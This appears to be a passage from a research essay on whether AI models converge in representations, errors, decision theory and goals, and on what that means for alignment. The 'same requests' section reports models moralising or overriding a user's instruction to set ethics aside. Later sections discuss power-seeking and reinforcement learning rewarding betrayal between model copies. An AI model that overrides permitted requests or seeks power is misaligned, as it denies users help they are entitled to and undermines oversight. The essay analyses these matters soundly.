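The most likely candidate is the wording of the problems. With small random weights, a transformer attends almost equally to every word, so the vector at the end of a prompt is close to an average over the whole prompt. In a simplified version, each word w has a random vector r_w of length 1, and a prompt x with L_x words gets the average

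f(x) = (1/L_x) · Σ c_x(w) · r_w

where c_x(w) is the number of times that w occurs in x. Since these vectors are nearly perpendicular, the products of different words almost vanish and

⟨f(x), f(y)⟩ ≈ Σ c_x(w) · c_y(w) / (L_x · L_y)

Any two untrained networks of this kind assign nearly the same similarities to all pairs of prompts, even though their random vectors differ. These similarities reflect only how many words the prompts share. The four benchmarks differ in wording and format, so their problems would form four groups in every untrained network. Usama and Chang cite work by Cui and colleagues showing that input statistics can inflate similarity scores.

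If this is right, the high baseline reflects the prompts as much as the networks. This explanation would also account for the near absence of agreement that Shang and colleagues found between untrained models, since they compared single concepts, which offer far less shared wording than whole exam questions.

A fall from 0.864 to 0.612 also doesn't show that the remaining similarity comes from the architecture, because training could erase the similarity based on word counts and build a different one based on meaning, with a lower score. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones would help distinguish these explanations. Each trained model should resemble the untrained ones if the similarity between trained models is left over from their design, but not if training has replaced one kind of similarity with another.

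### The same requests, six responses

Models can behave differently even when their scores on standard tests are close. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave the same requests to six leading models from different developers. In one set of 100 requests, the user asked for practical help with a situation but ignored its moral side. In one example, the user has missed a deadline, which seriously harmed the team, and asks what to do. Each request also had a second version. In the second version of this example, the user asks for a plan to protect themselves and tells the model not to dwell on ethics or honesty.

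The six models then classified one another's responses with authorship hidden. Each response received the label that the other five models chose most often. One label, "refusal-override", covers responses that put moral considerations first and withhold the tactical advice. Another covers responses that give the advice with no moral content.

| Model | Moral response instead of tactics, no instruction | Same, when told to leave ethics out | Tactics only, when told to leave ethics out |
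|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77 | 0 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57 | 0 | 89 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39 | 8 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 | 1 | 92 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25 | 0 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 24 | 16 | 77 |

The first column is less reliable than it looks. "Refusal" is a strong word for telling someone to admit they missed a deadline when nobody has asked for anything else. The labels were also designed for the second version of the requests. On the first version, the judges agreed only modestly (kappa 0.338, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). On the second, they agreed very well about whether a model had resisted the instruction (kappa 0.900).

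The instruction brought the models closer together and changed their order. Llama and DeepSeek, which moralised most by default, never resisted it, while GPT-5, which moralised least, rejected it most often. When Claude Opus 4.7 resisted, it usually gave the tactical advice but openly objected to the instruction, which it did 17 times out of 100. A model's default behaviour therefore did little to predict how it would respond to the instruction.

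DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is also visible. In 83 of its 100 responses to the instruction, the reasoning mentioned the moral concern and set it aside as a condition of the task. In the other 17, the reasoning didn't mention it. So in most cases the model had represented the concern but left it out of the answer. A model that objected could have represented the same concern equally well.

The models differed even more on other requests. When users asked to see step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5 gave an answer but declined to show its reasoning in 99 of 100 cases, while the other five models never did so. This looks more like a developer's policy than something the model learned about the world. When users asked for help with delicate tasks, such as comforting a bereaved friend, Claude Opus 4.7 asked a question first in 60 of 100 cases and Llama did so in 42. None of the other models did so more than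 five times.

For Llama, whose weights are public, Jalal-Kamali found part of the mechanism. He averaged the model's vectors just before responses that asked a question, subtracted the average before the other responses, and scaled the difference to a direction v of length 1. Removing that direction from every layer's vector h means replacing h with

h − (h · v) v

Removing the direction v reduced the number of responses that asked a question from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 in a second test. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. Pushing the vectors along v raised the share of responses that asked a question from 40% to 86%, and pushing them the opposite way lowered it to zero, although these strongest pushes were about as large as a typical vector.

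Llama's vectors have 8,192 dimensions, so removing one leaves nearly all of the layout intact. Two models could have nearly the same distances between inputs and still behave differently because of a single direction. That difference would barely affect a similarity score such as CKA unless the vectors varied a lot along that direction. Jalal-Kamali did not compare the six models' representations, so his study shows that such a difference is possible but not that it explains the gap between Llama and the others.

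### Making the same mistakes

There is also strong evidence that models give similar answers. Accurate models agree on most questions because they are right, so in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
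|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models. The fitted equation for Helm predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The figure is 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. The Platonic hypothesis would predict this trend, except that here the models converge on errors.

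Some of the trend may come from the questions. Those that good models still get wrong are more likely to include an especially tempting wrong option. Others may have a mistake in the answer key, so two good models are marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. Some models may also be related in ways that haven't been disclosed. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection.

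Shared errors make it less useful to ask several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right on 99.6%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but this doesn't support the study's conclusion that the group "knows" the answer, because 15 random guessers would do about as well if each question had four options.

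The same caution applies to some of the evidence from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Their errors had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, and the paper contrasts this with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. But if an error is the forecast minus the outcome, every forecaster's error contains the same outcome. For two forecasters whose predictions are pure noise, unrelated to each other or to events, the correlation is

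V / (V + v)

where V is the variance of the outcomes and v is the variance of the forecasts. For yes-or-no events that happen half the time, V is 0.25. If the forecasts vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, v is 0.04 and the correlation is 0.86, higher than any that the study found. The high correlations are therefore weak evidence that the three models reason alike.

Kim and colleagues' measure doesn't have this flaw, and they found similar effects in a task closer to a real decision. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. In simulated markets, each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, but the models' errors, measured against human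 ratings, were also correlated.

Shared errors complicate the use of models as judges. Kim and colleagues found that a model judge overrates weaker models because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The five judges on Jalal-Kamali's panel were all models, so their near-unanimous verdicts are not independent opinions.

Models can thus share many wrong answers while responding quite differently to delicate requests. On a multiple-choice exam, all models choose from the same few options, and the text they learn from contains the same popular misconceptions. There are more ways to respond to a person with a moral problem, and developers deliberately train models for this.

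### One box or two

Some choices have no agreed answer even when everyone accepts all the facts. The best known is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Box A contains $1,000, and box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take box B alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in box B if it predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted you would take both.

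Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about your payoff. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoffs are

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

two boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

so EDT takes one box. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about. The money is already in the box or not, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 in either case, so CDT takes two. The question has practical relevance for AI systems, because a model may have to deal with copies of itself, whose choices its own choice predicts but does not cause.

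Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues built a set of such problems, now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it has 407 questions with correct answers, such as what each theory recommends, and 130 questions about what the model itself favours, which have no objectively correct answer. The first study with this dataset, in 2024, found that models that scored higher on the questions with correct answers tended to side with EDT on the others.

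Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports the same trend among the company's recent models. It also reports an experiment that bears more directly on the cause. When a given model used more computation to reason before answering, it understood the theories better and agreed with EDT more often.

This experiment comes close to the test proposed for values, in which training stays fixed and only capability varies. A model's weights are the same at every level of effort, so differences in training data cannot explain the change. Longer reasoning may itself lead models towards one view, but it also gives them more time to recall what others have written about such problems, or to work out which answer the questioner expects. Since all these models come from one developer, the experiment cannot show that models from different developers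 would converge on the same view.

*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a blog post from June 2025, describes a smaller test that compared models from different developers. The leading models all chose one box, but their stated reasons differed. Some explicitly preferred EDT, while others reasoned more like functional decision theory (FDT) without naming it. Under FDT, you choose the output of your decision procedure that would have the best results, counting every place where that procedure runs, including inside the predictor. The post notes that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones, and that DeepSeek's agreement with OpenAI's models would be unsurprising if DeepSeek had copied them.

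In Newcomb's problem, FDT and EDT both recommend taking one box, so the choice alone doesn't distinguish them. They disagree in XOR blackmail, another problem in the dataset. A company may be facing a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A perfect predictor sends it a letter demanding $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the company will pay, or there is a scandal and the company will refuse. When the letter arrives, EDT recommends paying, because paying would be a sure sign that there is no scandal. FDT and CDT recommend refusing, because paying does nothing to prevent a scandal.

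If the chance of a scandal is 1%, a company that always pays loses an average of 0.99 × $100 million + 0.01 × $150 million, or $100.5 million. A company that always refuses loses only 0.01 × $150 million, or $1.5 million.

Claude Mythos 5 refused to pay. Anthropic found 102 answers in which the model worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always followed their shared recommendation. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it followed FDT in 10. The apparent trend towards EDT may therefore be a trend towards FDT, which gives the same answer as EDT to most of these questions. Mythos 5 itself judged what FDT recommends, and no expert has labelled the questions for that theory.

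The test itself may also influence the answers. Mythos 5's reply about blackmail identified the problem, named the paper it came from and stated the expected answer. Most DTBench questions are original, so a model cannot simply repeat a published answer, but it may still match the type of question to the view taken by authors it favours. The capability questions also leave little room to measure further improvement. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 gets 98% of them right, where guessing would give about 40%.

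Future training could also reverse the trend. Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that earn a high reward, may favour CDT because many of its methods select actions for the reward they cause. For example, several copies of a model might play a game in which each gains a little by betraying the others, but all lose if everyone does. If training compares the copies' scores with one another, those that betray always outscore those that cooperate, so training reinforces betrayal, even though all the copies would have done better by cooperating.

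## From shared world models to a single ideal agent

If capable systems come to represent the world in the same way, and perhaps to favour the same theory of decision, they may all be approaching one ideal. A theory of that ideal would then describe future AI before anyone has built it. The argument needs four premises:

1. As AI systems become more capable, their models of the world become more alike.
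2. These models approach a single limit, which is the correct model of reality.
3. Systems that predict equally well and have the same goal choose the same actions.
4. Capable systems come to have the same goals.

The theory usually proposed for this role is Universal AI, the study of an ideal agent named AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Hutter co-authored, calls Universal AI the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence and uses it as a formal basis for thinking about systems beyond human level. Calling something the endpoint of a scale doesn't commit anyone to all four premises. For example, perfect play is the endpoint of skill at chess, but two perfect players can choose different moves whenever several preserve a win.

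### What a competent agent has to know

The first premise has some mathematical as well as experimental support. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent competent at enough multi-step tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment. In their setting, the environment has finitely many states, the agent can always see the current one, and it can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

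The proof extracts the model by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can press an unreliable switch that works 70% of the time. Its goal is to press the switch 100 times and either have it work at most k times or have it work more than k times, and its first move commits it to one of the two. A competent robot bets on "more than k" when k is small and on "at most k" when k is large. If it changes its bet at k = 70, the switch must work about 70% of the time. Similar bets for every state and action recover the whole table of probabilities, without anyone looking inside the robot. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the recovered one, then

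|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the switch, an agent that achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 101 gives an error of at most 0.07. At depth 1,001, the error is at most 0.02. Even an agent that achieves only 10% of the best rate at that depth gives an error of at most 0.06, so even limited success on long goals requires an accurate model.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal even if its behaviour reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. Agents may also miss rare transitions, because the error can be large compared with a small transition probability. And the theorem shows that a world model can be recovered from the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

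In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt proved a related result for agents that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in their environment. These agents need to know more than an agent that pursues many goals in one unchanging environment. For example, they need to know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extends this work to agents that act partly at random, perform well only on average, and cannot see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also covers agents that cannot see the whole state, and shows that goals composed of two different sub-goals are enough to recover the agent's world model. Nayebi also proves that, under assumptions that rule out unnecessary distinctions, any two agents whose performance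 approaches the optimum must distinguish the same situations, up to a one-to-one relabelling.

Agreement up to a relabelling is the loosest kind of uniqueness in the theorems about trained networks, and here it covers only the distinctions that the agents' tasks test. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about designing world models, which need to capture only the properties relevant to their purpose. A robot lawnmower and a share-trading program could both be excellent at their tasks even if their world models had almost nothing in common. The first premise is therefore plausible for systems that do many of the same things, and Huh and colleagues restricted their own hypothesis in roughly this way.

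### Several theories of one world

Two agents can predict the same results for every action and still have different theories of the world. Nayebi proves that even perfect knowledge of what follows each action generally leaves open counterfactual questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on the same occasion. Suppose half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill without it and keep everyone else ill. Both theories predict the same recovery rates, so an agent that only needs to choose the better treatment gains nothing by deciding between them.

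Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, use a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to question whether shared concepts reveal what is fundamental. An object is "grue" if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before 2050. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but the two concepts lead to different predictions about emeralds first observed after 2050. "Grue" looks more complicated only because we started with green and blue. If we started with "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the colors in that definition, we would have to define green as "grue and observed before 2050, or bleen and not observed before 2050". Ordinary concepts might be just as contrived when defined in terms of whatever is fundamental, even if every network has them.

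They distinguish five claims that discussions of the Platonic hypothesis tend to merge:

| Claim | Ramidi and Scharp's position |
|---|---|
| Representations from different sources share a structure | accept |
| The shared structure is growing | no position |
| The shared structure is accurate | no position |
| Its accuracy is increasing | no position |
| It represents the fundamental structure of reality | reject |

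One of their arguments against the last claim is that networks also share representations of things that don't exist. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" are both close to the words for "serpent" and "monster", and pictures of dragons are close to pictures of serpents and monsters. Other shared concepts, such as "hot" and "cold", partly describe the observer. If you warm one hand and cool the other, then put both in room-temperature water, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one.

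These examples are effective against a claim about fundamental reality, but less so against the more modest claim that networks model the events behind their data, since those events include people writing about dragons. Ramidi and Scharp argue that texts and pictures share patterns because both come from human experience, in which certain things occur together. This is close to the common-cause explanation that experiments have not yet ruled out.

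Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise the separate problem that similarity scores cannot determine what a representation is about. They start from an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state normally occurs when a system sees a dog, but a horse in poor light also produces it. The state might represent dogs, in which case the system was wrong about the horse. Or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light", in which case the system was right. Two networks that both respond this way can be perfectly similar under either interpretation.

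A common solution is that a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and that its function comes from evolution. But in Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact copy of a person. The copy has no evolutionary history, so on this view its thoughts would be about nothing. Nicholas Shea answers that Swampman's states acquire content once he interacts with the world and learns from success and failure. Neural networks didn't evolve either, but on Shea's view training could give their states functions.

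If a representation's content is determined by how the network uses it, two networks with the same distances between inputs could still represent different things, because their later stages might use the vectors differently. Landau and Keren therefore ask for evidence about what a representation does inside the system and how it contributes to success or failure. Swapping vectors between language models provides some of this evidence, but only for simple facts.

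The content of representations may matter little for predicting what an AI system will do, because two systems with the same vectors and the same later processing will behave alike. But content does matter for the second premise, because a model can be correct only if it is about something in particular, and similarity alone doesn't establish that it is.

### Ideal prediction

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned this preference into a formula. Treat every theory as a computer program that outputs a sequence of observations, and give a program of L bits the weight 2^−L. A 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. The probability of a sequence x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

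M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

The formula describes an ideal predictor that compares the probabilities of the possible continuations to predict the next observation. Nobody can carry out the calculation in full, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell whether a program will ever produce more output.

A program's length depends on the programming language, or formally on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. In a language with "grue" as a built-in term, the theory that all emeralds are grue could be shorter than the theory that they are green. However, any universal machine can run another machine's programs using a translator of some fixed length c. Changing the machine therefore lengthens the shortest program for a sequence by at most c bits.

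This is enough to make ideal predictors agree about what they observe. Suppose a program of K bits generates an endless sequence of zeros and ones. That program alone ensures that M gives the sequence a probability of at least 2^−K, however long it gets. Whenever the predictor predicts the wrong digit, it has given the right one a probability of at most ½, so each mistake at least halves the probability of the sequence so far. After m mistakes, that probability is at most 2^−m. It can't fall below 2^−K, so the predictor never makes more than K mistakes.

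If K is 100 and the translator to another machine takes 50 bits, a predictor based on the first machine makes at most 100 mistakes and one based on the second at most 150. After the last mistake, both are always right, so they agree. A similar bound on total error holds for sequences that are partly random.

This is a form of convergence that doesn't depend on networks or their training. But it guarantees agreement only in the long run and only about the sequence that both predictors observe. The predictor with "grue" built in may predict that emeralds first found in 2050 will be blue, and correct this only when they turn out to be green. Neither predictor can determine whether it has made its last mistake.

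### Ideal action

AIXI applies the same idea to an agent that acts. In place of sequences, it considers every computable environment ν, a rule that gives the probability of each percept (an observation and a reward) after any series of actions. It combines them into one mixture:

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(percepts | actions)

K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for the environment ν. The weights are AIXI's prior, its degrees of belief before it has observed anything. AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under ξ, discounting later rewards.

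Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the choice of machine can affect AIXI's actions forever, even though it changes a predictor's number of mistakes by at most a constant. Unlike a predictor, which sees the next digit whatever it predicted, an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

To see how this happens, take an agent with two levers and only two possible worlds.

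| | Left lever | Right lever |
|---|---|---|
| Safe world | pays 0.3 every round | pays 0.8 every round |
| Trap world | pays 0.3 every round | pays nothing, and neither lever ever pays again |

The first agent gives each world a probability of ½. It values the right lever at ½ × 0.8 = 0.4 per round, more than the left lever's 0.3, so it pulls the right one. The second agent gives the safe world a probability of only 1/11, so it values the right lever at 0.8/11 ≈ 0.07 and pulls the left one.

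After a thousand rounds, the second agent has predicted every payment correctly but learned nothing about the right lever. Both worlds gave its observations the same probability, so by Bayes' rule the odds are still 10 to 1 in favour of the trap:

odds after 1,000 rounds = (10/1) × (1/1)^1000 = 10/1

The second agent would try the right lever only if it gave the safe world a probability above 0.375, and pulling the left lever never raises that probability. If the world is safe, the second agent will forever earn less than half of what it could. If the world is a trap, the first agent has already lost everything and the second was right. The two agents have the same goal, and before the first pull they make the same predictions about the left lever.

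Leike and Hutter's general construction works the same way. It starts with any computable policy π and a small number ε. It then adds an environment that behaves as the original mixture predicts while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from π. With the right weights, this environment keeps a probability of 1/(1 + ε) as long as the agent follows π. Departing from π then has an expected value of at most ε/(1 + ε), so AIXI keeps following π while the expected value of doing so is more than ε. The second agent's beliefs correspond to ε = 0.1.

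Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. With such a prior, an AIXI agent that earns a reward for each digit it predicts correctly might get only a third right, worse than tossing a coin. It could work out the next digit and still give the wrong answer, because it expects permanent punishment for changing its habits. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also shows that any agent that uses Bayes' rule over a similarly broad class of environments can have the same problem.

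The measure of intelligence that AIXI maximises also depends on the prior, which sets how much each computable environment counts towards an agent's average reward. For some choices of the universal machine that defines the prior, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as possible. So even if Universal AI is the endpoint of a scale of intelligence, that scale is not unique.

One could object that dogmatic priors are unnatural, and Leike and Hutter agree, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural prior. We could require that the machine and some reference machine can each imitate the other with a short translator, but then what counts as natural depends on the choice of reference machine. The requirement also may not exclude much, because with ε = 0.01 the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. Markus Müller tried to find a natural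 machine by looking for a stable set of weights based on how easily machines imitate one another, but no such set exists.

Exploration is a better remedy. A commenter in the forum discussion *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* suggests a learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent and makes it try many actions. With enough exploration, agents with different priors should come to agree. In the example, the operator would resolve the disagreement by pulling the right lever once, but in the trap world that pull is fatal. Leike and Hutter note that an existing method with guaranteed exploration requires the agent to take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. This problem disappears in one class of environments, where every mistake is recoverable and the agent's horizon keeps growing.

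These results refute the third premise as a general rule, but they don't show that real systems will act differently from one another. Language models learn from records of many people's actions, so they can predict the results of many actions they have never taken. Similar designs and training may also give them similar priors. In that case, any agreement in how they act would come from what their developers have in common, not from the nature of ideal agency, and it would be weakest for actions nobody has tried.

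AIXI is also an odd candidate for the limit that real systems approach. No computer can run it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI treats itself as outside its environment, so nothing there can overwrite its policy, whereas real AI runs on hardware that people can damage, copy or reprogram. A computable agent can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's answers for enough early steps in a table, but this shows only that a similar score doesn't require a similar mechanism.

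### Goals

Richens and colleagues describe how their theorem completes a set of three related methods. Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from behaviour and a world model, and their own method infers the world model from behaviour and a goal. A world model alone determines neither behaviour nor the goal. The agents in their theorem can be instructed to pursue any of a large class of goals, and they need the same accurate world model whichever goal they receive.

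This fits the orthogonality thesis, which Yudkowsky divides into a weak and a strong form in *Orthogonality Thesis*. The weak form is that for any achievable goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, some possible agent pursues it intelligently. The strong form adds that such an agent needn't be complicated, inefficient or defective, and that pursuing the goal involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving it.

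If aliens offered us enormous wealth for every paperclip, we would have no special trouble working out how to make them, and we would do scientific research and look after our health in order to make more. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way without being paid. It would also have no reason to change its goal. Yudkowsky compares it to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, since he could foresee the murders. The orthogonality thesis doesn't require every design to accept every goal. AIXI, for example, can pursue only rewards or other functions of what it perceives.

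Even the strong form is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people often mistakenly treat the thesis as evidence that intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice. The essay lists nine ways in which the goals of real systems could become similar. For instance, most developers want AI that is compatible with people, and such AI may be no harder to build than other kinds. It may be impossible to model social behaviour well without some real sense of social responsibility. Intelligent agents may also tend to discard incoherent moral views until they arrive at the same one. The essay doesn't estimate how likely any of these is. So the orthogonality thesis contradicts the claim that intelligence guarantees shared goals, but the fourth premise could still be true.

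Moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks, provides the most direct argument for convergence on a single ideal agent. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, humans and AI have a decent chance of agreeing on them. A capable system would discover them as it discovers theorems. Its developers might not like the result, because a genuine moral agent would follow the true values whether or not they wanted it to.

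The weak step is from knowing a moral truth to acting on it. A paperclip maker could predict perfectly what people would call right and use that knowledge only to deal with people. To close this gap, a realist must hold that understanding what is right motivates anyone who understands it. Yudkowsky notes that most modern philosophers mean something else by a link between moral judgment and motivation. *Against Coercion* itself observes that moral agents can break moral laws, unlike physical ones. Defining "intelligent" or "understand" to exclude a paperclip maker wouldn't make it any less capable.

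A more promising route is to give systems goals that refer to facts they can discover. Suppose two medical systems both aim to save as many patients as possible, but one expects drug A to work best and the other drug B. Better evidence will lead them to the same choice. Similarly, if there are moral facts, developers could build systems that aim to do whatever is right, and the systems' specific aims would become more similar as they learned more. But they would share an ultimate goal from the start, because the developers chose it. Learning more about the world would not make a third system with a different ultimate goal agree with them.

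*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values. It argues that evolved intelligence is full of values, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible for animals, but it doesn't help the argument for a single ideal agent. If values determine what a system learns, systems with different values should learn different models of the world, as Nayebi's theorem also allows. Convergence on world models and convergence on values would then depend on each other, so neither could begin among systems with different goals.

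Agents with different goals may still act alike in some respects, because money, computing power and influence are useful for almost anything. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but doubts that the claim predicts much. It isn't always possible to tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its final goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Even then, similar behaviour wouldn't make the agents allies, since two of them could compete for the same resources for incompatible goals.

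Current models do give similar answers to many questions about values, but shared text and similar post-training can explain most of that agreement.

### Would convergence make alignment easier?

Alignment researchers have a practical reason to hope for shared representations. If every capable system develops the same concepts, methods for reading one model's internal states should work on later models. A system that models people accurately should also have a concept of what they value, so developers might only need to find that concept and make the system act on it.

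This hope depends on why models converge as well as whether they do. Models may agree only because people chose and recorded their training data. Such agreement would still be useful for alignment, but it would depend on how developers train their systems. If future systems learn mainly from their own experiments or from simulations, their concepts might drift away from ours.

Adding data from every source might not prevent this. Physicists use different theories at different scales, and the connections between them are often complicated. For instance, a gas of molecules and a gas of particles of light both have a temperature, but temperature doesn't measure the same microscopic quantity in both. A system trained on quantum simulations might have nothing close to our concept of a chair, and one trained on everything might use several sets of concepts that don't combine neatly. This is only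 a reason for doubt, because existing models already handle text about both chairs and quantum mechanics, and nobody has trained a general system without human data to compare them with.

Even if AI systems and humans permanently agreed on concepts, the harder part of alignment would remain. A system could have exactly our concept of human welfare and use it to help people, manipulate them, or just predict what they will buy.

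Shared world models would still help with oversight. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the world model from a capable agent and using it to check whether the agent's plans are safe. Their bound on the extracted model's error tightens as agents get better at long tasks, which is when the risks are greatest. An accurate world model also helps overseers infer goals from behaviour. But Richens and colleagues note that overseers can fully determine an agent's goal only if they know how it would behave in several different environments. Two systems with different goals may behave identically in every environment their developers have tested.
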